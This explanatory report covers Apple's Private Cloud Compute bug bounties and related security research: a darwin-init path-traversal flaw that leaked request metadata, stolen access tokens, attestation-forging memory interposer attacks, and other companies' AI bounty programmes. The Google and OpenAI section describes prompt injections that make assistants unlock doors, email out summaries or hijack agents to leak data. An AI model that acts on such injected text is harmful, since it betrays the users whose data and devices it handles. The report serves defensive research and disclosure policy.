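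9to5Mac's *Apple security bounties slashed as Mac malware grows* confirmed the new rates but reported no reply from Apple to its request for comment. Apple's general remark about rare attacks comes closest to explaining the cuts. AppleInsider partly defended them, arguing that Apple has far more iPhone users than Mac users to protect. In August 2026, 9to5Mac's *Apple’s baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense* suggested that AI was the reason. AI tools are good at finding TCC bypasses and sandbox escapes, so Apple may have cut those awards, and later limited how many reports a researcher can have open, to cope with the volume. The theory fits the timing, but it is the columnist's inference, and Apple's 2025 announcement does not give AI as a reason.

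The Google results give Fitzl's warning some support. Professional researchers seem to respond to pay, and an 84% cut in the award for a full TCC bypass is large. However, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an increase, and researchers may respond differently to a cut. The risk of private sales also depends on the flaw. Exploit brokers tend to offer far more than bounties do, but only for a narrow selection of flaws, and their customers may find a Mac privacy bypass less useful than a way into a locked iPhone. If AI tools have made such bypasses much easier to find, a smaller award might still bring in plenty of reports, though perhaps from different people.

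PCC's rewards have not changed. In 2024 Apple described them as comparable to its iOS rewards, and the top award for both was $1,000,000. An iPhone attack can now earn twice that before bonuses. Apple offers bonuses for attacks on beta software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, but PCC has neither beta releases nor Lockdown Mode. A researcher who could attack either system therefore has less reason to choose PCC than in 2024.

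In 2025 Apple also advertised $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud and $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks apps that users download to a Mac. It did so because nobody had yet demonstrated either attack. The same reasoning would justify a larger top award for PCC if the current $1 million award goes unclaimed.

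## A worked case: the 2026 flaw in how Apple's servers start up

Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for a PCC flaw he found using the virtual research environment. He is the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-20685, let an attacker plant files on a PCC node while it started up. Selmanaj used it to make a node send its internal logs to a server he controlled.

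### How a node starts

The first program to run above the kernel on a PCC node is darwin-init. According to Selmanaj's own account, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program fetches the node's configuration, then downloads, unpacks and installs the packages the node needs. Apple calls these packages cryptexes. They are signed bundles of code and data that contain the node's operating system and services. Finally, darwin-init restarts everything above the kernel, and the node's normal services begin.

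Throughout this process, darwin-init runs as root, the account with the widest powers over a system's files. It writes to the node's data volume before the services that enforce the node's usual restrictions are running, and any file it leaves there is still present when those services start. A full restart should remove the file, because the Secure Enclave then discards the volume's encryption keys. An attacker would therefore probably have to interfere again after each full restart.

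### The unchecked path

An archive packs many files into one and stores a name for each. A name can include folders and an instruction to go up a folder, so a program that unpacks archives should check that no name leads out of the destination folder. Without that check, whoever made the archive can put files anywhere the program is allowed to write. This type of flaw, called path traversal, is old. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, also lists CVE-2007-4559, a similar 2007 flaw in Python's archive tools.

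In PCC, darwin-init had dedicated code for Apple's archive formats and a general routine for all others. The general routine appended each file name in the archive to the destination folder's path without checking the name. The open-source unpacking library has security options, but Apple had not turned them on. Because darwin-init runs as root, a malicious archive could write files as root.

Sentry identifies two safeguards that could have prevented this. The first, a function for validating the package configuration, is empty in Apple's published source code, so it accepts anything. The second was an optional hash of each package, which the node could compare with the downloaded file. An attacker who supplied the configuration could leave the hash out, as Selmanaj did.

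He also had to get the node to finish starting. If any package fails to install, the node hangs with no services running. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that his archive contained a valid package as well as the stray files, so installation succeeded.

Apple's source code and research environment both contributed to this finding. An empty function is obvious in source code but easy to miss in a compiled program. Selmanaj still needed a running copy of the software to prove that the attack worked.

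### What leaked

PCC nodes accept only code that Apple has signed for them, so Selmanaj could not run whatever program he liked, even though he could write files as root. But a planted file can change how an approved program behaves. He chose the log filter, splunkloggingd, which starts when it finds a configuration file on the data volume, and planted a configuration that sent the logs to his own server.

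During test requests, according to Cyber Security News, those logs exposed:

- the identifier of the app behind each request, and the type of task
- request identifiers, and metadata used to group devices
- the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, in the prompt and the answer
- timings, including how long the model took to produce its first token
- details of speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a model by guessing several tokens ahead
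- events on the node and the activity of CloudBoard, which handles its requests

This list does not include the text of prompts and answers, which ThreatCluster says did not leak. The metadata is still sensitive because it could show, for example, that someone had summarised a very long document in a particular app. ThreatCluster adds that the data could help an attacker fingerprint users, which means recognising the same person across several requests. Apple seems to have had similar concerns, since comments in its source code reportedly mark some of these values as unsuitable for public logs.

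A user's phone would probably not have detected anything wrong. PCC's attestation appeared to cover the approved software and packages but not the files on the data volume, so a node running genuine programs with a planted configuration looked the same as a clean one. Apple's fix stops archives from writing outside their folder, but it does not by itself extend attestation to the data volume, so another flaw that let an attacker write there could have similar effects.

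### What an attacker would need in production

Selmanaj tested the attack only in the VRE. The virtual machine was his, so he could give darwin-init any configuration he wanted. An attacker in one of Apple's data centres would have to find a way to control that configuration.

Apple describes the attacker as someone in a privileged network position, which rules out an ordinary user sending a malicious prompt. Even that position may not be enough, because the node would reject a substituted archive if its real configuration included a hash for each package. The attacker would then also have to change the configuration at its source or get the node to accept a false one. How hard that is depends on how Apple delivers and authenticates configurations inside its data centres, which a virtual machine on a Mac can't reproduce. The most likely attackers are a malicious employee or an intruder already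 inside Apple's network, and PCC is supposed to withstand both.

Because Apple adapted the startup process for the VRE, a fault found there might not exist on a real server. Apple's entry in the public CVE catalogue, published by MITRE, lists the affected product as "Private Cloud Compute Server Software" and says the fix is in PCC release 5E290.3. This confirms that the server software contained the flaw, but not that anyone could have exploited it on Apple's network. Selmanaj broke into a copy of the PCC software, although the headline of Belfiore (2026), *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, says he succeeded in hacking Apple.

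Apple's audit of PCC provisioning offers limited reassurance about the rest. The auditor, EY, found the controls effective for a year that almost certainly included releases with this flaw. Those controls may have made the attack harder. But an auditor can find that every process works even when a program those processes approved has a serious bug.

### From CVE number to public account

| Date | Event |
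|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | Apple reserves the CVE number |
| 18 May 2026 | Apple publishes the CVE entry, which names the fixed release |
| 31 July 2026 | Sentry publishes Selmanaj's account |
| 10 August 2026 | The technology press begins to cover the case |

These dates do not show how long the repair took. Companies often reserve CVE numbers in batches, so Selmanaj may have reported the flaw before or after 11 November. Apple may also have installed the fixed release on its servers before it published the entry.

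For the 74 days between Apple's entry and Sentry's post, the public knew little about the flaw. Apple wrote that an attacker "may be able to leak sensitive information" and that it had improved the validation of a path. The entry links to a section on darwin-init in Apple's release notes, so a specialist could have guessed where the problem was. But in the entry's description, Apple did not disclose that the flaw allowed writing files as root, or what kind of information could leak. Sentry promised a more detailed technical paper "in the coming weeks", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

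### A medium score and a large award

CVE-2026-20685 has a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for describing how serious a flaw is. The record at MITRE shows that CISA added the score 43 minutes after Apple published the entry, though Cyber Security News attributes the score to Apple. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a copy of the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, labels the score "Secondary" and shows that the database's own analysis was still pending that day.

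For a flaw like this one, a CVSS score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The first part measures impact:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA rated the loss of confidentiality as high, which has a value of 0.56, and the other two as zero. The impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60.

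The second part measures how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw:

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The 0.62 means that the attacker must be on the same network as the target or one close to it. The other values mean that the attack is not complex, needs no existing privileges on the target, and requires no action from a user. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

Several of these choices are debatable, and the same formula gives quite different results if they change:

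| Assumption | Score |
|---|---|
| CISA's choices | 6.5 (medium) |
| Confidentiality loss is low, because no prompts leaked | 4.3 (medium) |
| The attacker already needs high privileges | 4.5 (medium) |
| Integrity loss is high, because the attacker can write files as root | 8.1 (high) |
| The operator marks confidentiality as especially important | 8.3 (high) |

CISA's score of zero for integrity is the hardest to defend now, because the attack works by changing files on the node. But at the time, Apple's entry described only a leak and Sentry had not yet published its account, so the score was reasonable given what the public knew.

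The last row comes from an optional part of CVSS that lets an organisation adjust a score for its own systems. The basic score does not account for what an operator has promised its customers. A leak of request metadata from an ordinary web server might be embarrassing, but in PCC it breaks the product's central promise.

Apple's bounty is based on that promise. The $150,000 is the full reward for leaking request data or other sensitive information from a privileged network position. CISA and Apple both considered the attacker's position, but for different purposes. CVSS helps organisations compare thousands of unrelated flaws and decide what to fix first. A bounty also has to persuade skilled people to spend months on a difficult target. A large award for a medium flaw therefore doesn't mean that Apple or CISA made a mistake.

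### What other researchers can learn from the award

The case clarifies some points that Apple's rules leave open. Apple paid for an attack that the researcher had shown only in the VRE, so researchers do not always have to demonstrate a flaw on a live server. It also paid the full amount although no prompt or answer text appears to have leaked. "Sensitive information" can therefore include metadata, at least when as much of it leaks as did here. It is still unclear whether Apple would pay for a leak of prompt lengths alone.

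One award is little evidence of how secure PCC is. Few credited findings have become public since the bounty opened. This could mean that the software is very secure, that few people have studied it closely, or that Apple has fixed other flaws without much publicity. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many people have searched, for how long, and how many valid reports Apple has received. Selmanaj is also not a typical participant, because he runs a security company, and the publicity may be worth as much to it as the money.

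### Stolen access tokens

Another credited finding concerns the tokens that give a device access to PCC. In *Too Private to Tell* (2026), Zhou, Zhao and two colleagues at Ohio State University used traffic analysis and reverse engineering to study how Apple issues these tokens. They found that an attacker could steal tokens from one device and use them on another. Apple assigned the flaw CVE-2025-43509 and paid a bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*.

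A thief could run automated programs on other systems, such as Linux, and resell Apple's models as a general AI service. The victim would see what looked like an outage, probably because the thief had used up the victim's daily allowance of requests. The relay that hides users' network addresses from Apple would hide the thief's address too, so Apple could not trace the abuse.

In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens from the login keychain, a store of passwords and other credentials, to the iCloud keychain, where the kernel checks that a program has permission to read them. Help Net Security says this makes theft harder but doesn't fully fix the problem. A complete fix would have to tie each token to one device without making the device's owner identifiable.

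The flaw Selmanaj found was in software that runs on Apple's servers, so Apple could repair it without users doing anything. The keychain change protects only people who install the macOS update. The token flaw also shows that part of PCC's security depends on the user's computer, which the server images and the VRE do not cover.

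## Third-party clouds, live research servers and hardware attacks

Until June 2026, every PCC node ran on Apple's own chips. That month Apple began sending some requests to Google's data centres, where the processors, accelerators and security chips come from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Researchers cannot reproduce this hardware on a Mac, so Apple has promised to let them use some of the real servers.

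### What moved to Google Cloud

The Google servers take the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Apple developed the new models with technology from Google's Gemini family, but says it keeps complete control of the PCC software wherever the servers are. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust:

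- Intel's processors have Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature that applies confidential computing to a whole virtual machine.
- NVIDIA supplies Blackwell accelerators, which extend the protection to the chips that run the model.
- Google's Titan chip checks that the server's firmware and startup process are intact.

In theory, TDX makes it unnecessary to trust the host, the software managing the physical server. Apple does not rely on this, because someone who controls the host may still learn secrets through a side channel, an indirect trace such as timing. The timeline at Unmitigated Risk supports this caution, listing two attacks on TDX in 2024 alone, TDXdown and Heckler. Apple therefore wanted attestation to cover the host as well as the virtual machine, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a report on a conference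 talk by Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić. Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple wrote an open-source host stack for PCC so that outsiders can inspect it. The keys that identify a node are in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input.

Krstić also presented a scale for cloud AI security. Services at level 0 rely mainly on policies. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable servers, level 2 adds verifiable transparency and non-targetability, and level 3 adds defences against advanced side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple devised the scale, so it is weak evidence of how PCC compares with its rivals, but researchers can use it to see which attacks Apple expects the new servers to withstand.

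In June Apple said the Google servers would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview. A researcher who found a gap in July could not easily have known whether it was a flaw or a protection Apple had not yet turned on.

### Why a Mac cannot stand in for these servers

Apple's virtual research environment runs software for Apple chips on a Mac with an Apple chip. Intel processors use different instructions, which the Mac could emulate, but slowly. The emulator could imitate the commands of TDX, but Intel would not have certified its signing key, so nobody else would accept its attestations. Imitations of the Titan chip and NVIDIA's accelerators would have the same problem. An emulator would also get the timing wrong, and many side-channel attacks depend on timing.

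Renting a cloud server gets a researcher closer to PCC's setup. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google's customers could rent confidential virtual machines with one type of Blackwell accelerator. These servers encrypt data as it moves between processor and accelerator, which is worth studying. But their processors are from AMD, not Intel, and a customer controls only the virtual machine, not the host beneath it. Renting one would not show how PCC's own host software behaves.

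### Apple's promise of research mode

In June 2026, Apple committed to publishing all the binaries, providing public research tools, and offering researchers access to "live PCC nodes in research mode" through its bounty programme. Details and an updated security guide were to follow later in the year.

Apple's security blog had no further post about PCC by mid-September, and no application form or eligibility rules seem to have appeared by early December. It is unclear who may apply, how long their access will last, or whether they will control the virtual machine, the host or both. Apple selects applicants for its research iPhones but lets anyone download the VRE. Servers with Blackwell accelerators are expensive, so Apple will probably ration access to them. Short bookings, like those for Google's kvmCTF, would admit more people than year-long loans.

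Apple has not defined "live" either. It probably means a real, working server in a data centre, because research mode on a server handling users' requests would break Apple's rule against privileged access to running nodes.

### What a live research server needs

Apple has not published a design for research mode. The table's middle column lists what Apple has said about PCC in general, and the last column is inference.

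| Need | Apple's stated position | What research mode would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from user traffic | Nobody has privileged access to a node that handles user data | Invented requests, a separate load balancer and no route to production nodes |
| An attestation that phones refuse | Devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved | A signed mark of research mode, and a ban on the machine's own keys |
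| Resets between researchers | Nodes with Apple chips discard their storage keys at every restart | Fresh firmware on every chip that can store it, then a new attestation |
| Limits on attacking the host | The host is part of what PCC's security depends on | Permission to attack the host, on a machine with no other users |

The attestation is the hardest of these to get right. A research server might run the same software as a production server, but with a switch turned on that opens a debugging tool. If the attestation does not record the switch's setting, a phone cannot distinguish the two servers. Apple could prevent this by giving research mode its own software measurement and leaving that measurement off the list that phones accept.

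Even this would not be enough if a researcher extracted the server's signing key. The key belongs to a genuine chip, so its holder could falsely attest that the server was running production software. Apple would need to permanently bar the chip itself, and other PCC nodes would also have to refuse it, since they now check attestations for users' devices.

Resets protect the researchers as well as Apple. One participant could hide a program in an accelerator's firmware and use it to copy the next participant's exploit. Restarting the operating system would not remove the program, so the operator would have to rewrite the firmware from a clean copy, check its measurements, and keep the server out of use if any of them differed.

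Researchers need to know whether a hostile host can read a user's prompt, so rules that forbid attacks on the host would prevent much of the useful testing. The operator could instead allow any software attack within the assigned machine and forbid attempts to reach other machines. It could also block most outgoing traffic and ask participants to get approval before trying anything that might permanently change a chip.

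### Attacks through the memory slot

Researchers could not use a remote research server to test attacks that involve opening the machine. These attacks have become much cheaper to carry out. In 2025, researchers published three that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt protected data before sending it to memory, so an interposer captures only encrypted values. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that on current server chips, the same data at the same physical address always gives the same encrypted value as long as the key doesn't change. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to read it.

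WireTap used this to build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. The attack worked on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older feature that protects a single program, in servers with DDR4 memory. Battering RAM instead used a device that made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. According to its inventors, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the device "turns malicious" at the flip of a switch and redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker flips the switch after startup, so the server's startup checks find nothing wrong.

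*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap's method to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, the technology in Apple's Google-hosted servers. The researchers cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such equipment, but they built theirs for under $1,000 using tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts. The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they altered the server's operating system to place the data they wanted there.

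They then watched Intel's own attestation software create a signature on a machine that Intel's system had classed as fully up to date. To calculate a signature, the software uses a secret number to choose which entries to look up in a table. The researchers recovered this number piece by piece by recognising the encrypted form of each entry. With a 16-entry table, for example, each lookup would reveal four bits of the number. From the full number, they could work out the signing key and use it to sign false attestations on any computer.

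The test most relevant to AI services used a web interface for a language model. The researchers combined a forged TDX attestation with a real NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. The service passed both checks while running without any hardware protection. A user who checked the attestations would have had no reason to suspect that the server's owner could read their prompts.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
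|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Up to about $1,000 | Protected data and attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a DDR4 server | About $50 | Reading and writing memory that Intel SGX protects; AMD's equivalent for virtual machines is also affected |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a DDR5 server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations, reuse of an NVIDIA attestation, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
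| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Software only | No special hardware | The secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives attestation keys |

The costs for the first two come from The Hacker News and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack in the last row. Its first stage runs the attacker's code on AMD's security processor, and its second bypasses the access controls on the fuses that store the chip's root secret. PCC's Google servers use Intel processors, so this attack does not apply to them, but it shows that a chip's root secret can leak without anyone opening the server.

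Physical access is much harder to get in a guarded data centre than in a blockchain network, where anyone may contribute a server from home. Several of TEE.fail's targets were blockchain services. The attack takes only three minutes, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), so a dishonest technician is the more plausible threat to PCC. The technician would also need control of the host. PCC's attestation of the host should expose an altered operating system at startup, though it might miss one that an attacker took over later. This assessment of PCC is an inference from the published designs, since none of these teams attacked it.

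Secret, one of the broken blockchain services, shared a single master key among all its servers, so one compromised server exposed the whole network. In PCC, one compromised node would expose only the requests that reached it.

### The hardware ledger and two roots of trust

Software attestation lets a phone check which program a server runs, but not whether the server is in a guarded building or on an attacker's desk. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in secure locations. Apple has an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which could serve this purpose. As with the log of software releases, Apple cannot quietly remove an entry.

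Apple presents the ledger as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with or replaces equipment before it enters service. If an attacker added a server to the fleet, it would either be missing from the ledger or leave a permanent entry that investigators could find. Apple has not explained which components the ledger lists, who may read it, or whether a phone checks it before sending a request. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asked how users can find out where a particular request was processed. Users could find this out if their phone kept the ledger entry of each server it used.

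An interposer would probably escape the ledger. It has no identity of its own to record, and the listed processor stays in place.

Apple's second defence is to require at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. A root of trust is the chip or key that attestation ultimately depends on. TDX has only one, software signed by Intel, so TEE.fail had to break only that. If PCC also requires a matching statement from Google's Titan chip, a forged Intel statement will not be enough.

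The benefit depends on how independent the two roots are. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of defeating each root. If the roots are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 in 2,500. If defeating the first gives the attacker an even chance of defeating the second, the chance of defeating both rises to 1 in 100.

The independence looks weakest at Google, which makes the Titan chip and also controls physical access to the servers. An outside thief would have to defeat both Intel's root and Google's, but a group of dishonest Google employees might already have one and could attack the other with an interposer. An additional check by NVIDIA or Apple could close this gap, but Apple has not said which roots cover which components. For a separate product, Confidential Space, Google lets customers use an Intel service to verify attestations, which helps against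 false checks by Google but not against a stolen Intel key.

### Attacks that chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD both exclude these physical attacks from their products' threat models. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the company's position had not changed after that attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* said the same about attacks like Battering RAM.

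The companies have a case, because they cannot guard buildings that belong to their customers, and stronger encryption involves a trade-off. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, which prevented this kind of attack, but it covered only 512 MB of memory, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a software update could not change how current processors encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new chips. Intel offers an integrity check on some recent processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM.

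Intel advises anyone who relies on a server to understand who protects it physically. A company renting a few machines can ask the cloud provider, but someone using their phone to summarise an email cannot, so Apple has to judge the server's physical security for them.

Apple, by contrast, includes physical access in one of the three threat classes for its bounty, so a TEE.fail attack that exposed PCC users' prompts would fall within its stated concerns. But Apple lists no reward for opening a server, so a researcher could spend months on such an attack without knowing whether Apple would pay.

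Testing one would also be difficult because, although researchers can buy Intel and NVIDIA hardware, a complete PCC server includes Google's own security chip and host configuration. Apple and Google could solve this by inviting selected researchers to a supervised laboratory with retired PCC servers. A dedicated reward for physical attacks would make more sense once that laboratory existed.

### Who fixes a flaw, and who pays

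Apple and Google do not appear to have published how they divide responsibility for flaws in the shared servers. The likely arrangement below is inferred from their separate rules and roles.

| Location of the flaw | Who would receive and fix it | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC software | Apple | Apple, under its PCC categories |
| Google's host software | Google, with Apple for the parts they wrote together | Google; also Apple if the attack exposes user data |
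| NVIDIA's firmware | NVIDIA writes the fix and Google installs it | Apple, if the researcher demonstrates an attack on PCC |
| Intel's processor | Intel, though some flaws need new hardware | Perhaps Apple, since Intel has suspended its bounty |

In November 2026, Google raised the possible payment for the second row. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reported a top award for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control. It is unclear whether taking over one PCC host would qualify, because a single host is far less than Google's whole cloud.

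A company can also find flaws in another company's product. According to the Unmitigated Risk timeline, Google found in 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure method to check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Attackers could load malicious microcode on servers that were supposed to protect confidential virtual machines. Google had the skills to find the flaw and a strong interest in getting it fixed, but the faulty check was part of AMD's product.

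Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed command makes NVIDIA's firmware reveal part of another user's prompt. NVIDIA has to write new firmware and Google has to install it. If attestation covers the firmware, as Apple says, Apple must also approve the new measurement and withdraw the old one. Until Apple withdraws the old measurement, phones could continue to trust a server running the flawed firmware, even after NVIDIA has announced the fix.

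The researcher must first decide where to send the report. If the researcher tells NVIDIA first, Apple may hear about the flaw from NVIDIA and treat the researcher's later submission as a duplicate. Apple may also turn away a researcher who reports to it first, under its rules on third-party products. Apple is best placed to receive these reports because it made the privacy promise and decides which software phones will trust. It could accept any attack that exposes PCC user data, pass the details to the right supplier, and treat the date of the first report to any of the companies as the submission date for its own bounty.

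## Programmes that test live services, open components or contest targets

Apple gives PCC researchers a copy of its server software and pays for the vulnerabilities they demonstrate with it. Most companies that run AI services don't provide their server software. Some let outsiders attack the live product, and some hire auditors. Researchers can also study the open-source programs that many AI services use, or enter contests lasting a few days or weeks in which a sponsor offers prize money.

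### Live products at Google and OpenAI

Google (2023) added its first reward criteria for AI bugs to its existing bounty in October 2023. In October 2025 it launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, and two of its managers said the earlier scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products.

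Google's new programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet Google's examples of qualifying bugs, listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include one prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The two are consistent if Google judges an attack by its result. Hidden text that changes or leaks a victim's data can earn a reward, but if it makes an assistant say something offensive, that is a content problem, which Google wants people to report through the product itself.

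An attack that changes a victim's account or data is worth up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search, and up to $15,000 in standard products, such as AI Studio. The maximum for leaks of sensitive data is $15,000 in both groups. TechRadar reports that a single bug hunter can earn up to $30,000 for hacking Gemini.

Apple offers $250,000 for a remote attack that gets request data out of PCC. The number of potential victims probably explains part of the difference, because a poisoned email reaches only its recipients, while a compromised server can expose everyone whose requests it handles. Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal model parameters, which Apple's PCC categories don't mention.

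OpenAI runs two programmes, one of which is a security bounty for ordinary vulnerabilities in its systems. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the top reward had risen to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, and that OpenAI was planning an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that might not count as a security vulnerability. It covers text that takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, ways around account bans, and model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty, and OpenAI's staff may move reports between the two programmes. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes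 runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

A hijack of someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, but reliability is a poor measure of harm. An attack that works one time in ten will hijack about 100 agents if the attacker sends it to 1,000 people whose agents read their email. The rule would suit an infrastructure bounty even less. A bug that gave one user another's answer once in every million requests would fall far short of the threshold, but it could happen several times a day on a large service.

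### Google Cloud's $250,000 reward

Google pays more for flaws in the cloud platform beneath its products. The top reward in its cloud bounty used to be $101,010, according to heise online's *Bug bounty program*. At the end of October 2026, Google added a $250,000 tier called Root-in-Cloud.

To earn Google Cloud's top bounty of US$250,000, a researcher must be able to take full administrative control of any Google Cloud project or organisation without prior access to it. *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026) lists the shortcuts that Google rules out, including stolen credentials, social engineering and projects with a special setup. *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000* (Antipov, 2026) explains that "full control" means powers comparable to the project owner's, or complete control of the system that manages permissions.

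Google provides a designated service account so that researchers can prove such an attack on its live cloud without breaking into a customer's project. A service account is an identity that programs use in place of a person's login. Google asks for cryptographic proof that the researcher got into the account, which might be a message signed with a key that only someone in control of the account could use. The account has the same purpose as the secret flag in Google's kvmCTF, but it is on the live cloud.

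Google has stricter rules for Borg, the system that runs its production software. A researcher who gets code running there must stop immediately. Anyone who then extracts credentials, gains more privileges or moves to other machines is disqualified, according to Antipov. A panel decides whether the researcher's starting point could have led to control of an arbitrary project, so running code in Borg does not guarantee the $250,000. These rules protect customers, but they prevent the researcher from demonstrating the most valuable part of the attack, which would be possible in the researcher's own virtual machine. The researcher has to accept the panel's estimate of where the attack would have led.

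Live testing can still uncover serious flaws. VPNCentral's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability* describes attacks that ran code in Google's production environment through Application Integration, a service Google manages for its customers. One attack chain earned $75,000 because Google judged the access it gave more dangerous than the first chain's. Google could fix the service without asking customers to install anything.

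### Private AI clouds with hired auditors

Google and Meta make privacy promises similar to Apple's for PCC, Google for Private AI Compute and Meta for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Google hired NCC Group to review its system, and Meta hired Trail of Bits.

The public has less access than the auditors had. Google has a transparency log for its server software but does not appear to offer outsiders a copy they can run. Even with a copy, researchers would struggle to reproduce the whole service, because it depends on Google's own accelerators. Meta said in 2025 that it planned to publish some components of Private Processing and add the system to its bug bounty.

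Google does not appear to have set a separate reward for breaking Private AI Compute. A leak of user data might fit its AI programme, where the maximum for that kind of flaw is $15,000, or its cloud bounty if the fault lay in the underlying platform. Researchers would have a better reason to study the system if Google named it in one of those programmes and specified a reward. The best place to start would be the phone apps and the confidential computing platform, which NCC Group did not review.

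### Flaws in shared open-source software

A company can build much of an AI service from open-source parts. A gateway such as LiteLLM forwards each request to a suitable model. An inference engine such as vLLM, or a server such as NVIDIA's Triton, runs the model. The engine usually runs in a container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the container to the accelerator.

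Researchers can install these programs on their own computers and read the code, so no operator has to build a research environment for them. They typically start where the program accepts untrusted data, such as a prompt, an image or a model file. They send thousands of malformed versions until the program crashes, use a debugger to find out why, and try to turn the crash into control of the program.

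A flaw found this way affects every operator that runs the vulnerable version with the relevant feature turned on. Trend Micro gives two examples from 2025, when the hacking contest Pwn2Own first had an AI category. One was a critical memory error in Redis, a database that many services use for temporary data, and the other let an attacker gain extra privileges through the Container Toolkit. A single exploit for either could work against many companies.

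PwnEscape, the Linux flaw that let a virtual machine attack its host through the networking code, affected a deeper shared layer that almost every large cloud uses to keep customers apart, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The flaw became known because Vercel, which hosts web applications, had offered money for attacks on its own service. Yibelo, who reported it, wrote that Vercel then identified and notified other affected providers.

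Repairs are also harder to coordinate than in a service with one operator. Linux's developers fixed PwnEscape with a single change that added a check in five places, but every cloud company then had to install it. Anyone can read such a change and work out what was wrong. Michael Cote, who leads Google's cloud bounty, told Sugue that the sharpest rise in exploited vulnerabilities came from flaws that were already public. An operator that finds a flaw in its own private code can repair its servers before attackers learn that the flaw exists.

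It is often unclear who should pay someone who finds a flaw in an open component. All the companies that use the component benefit from a fix, but none of them is responsible for it, and a project run by volunteers may have no money for rewards. Large users sometimes fund rewards themselves, as Google does for Linux with kvmCTF. Besides the top reward for a full escape, kvmCTF pays $100,000 for writing to any part of the host's memory and $50,000 for reading it, according to SecurityWeek. Companies can also withdraw this support. Rudra (2026) reported in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty in October 2026.

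An operator that depends on vLLM could reasonably pay for vLLM flaws under its own bounty if the researcher shows that the flaws threaten its service. Vercel did this for Linux flaws. Under Apple's general guidelines, however, reports about third-party software go to the developer, who may pay nothing.

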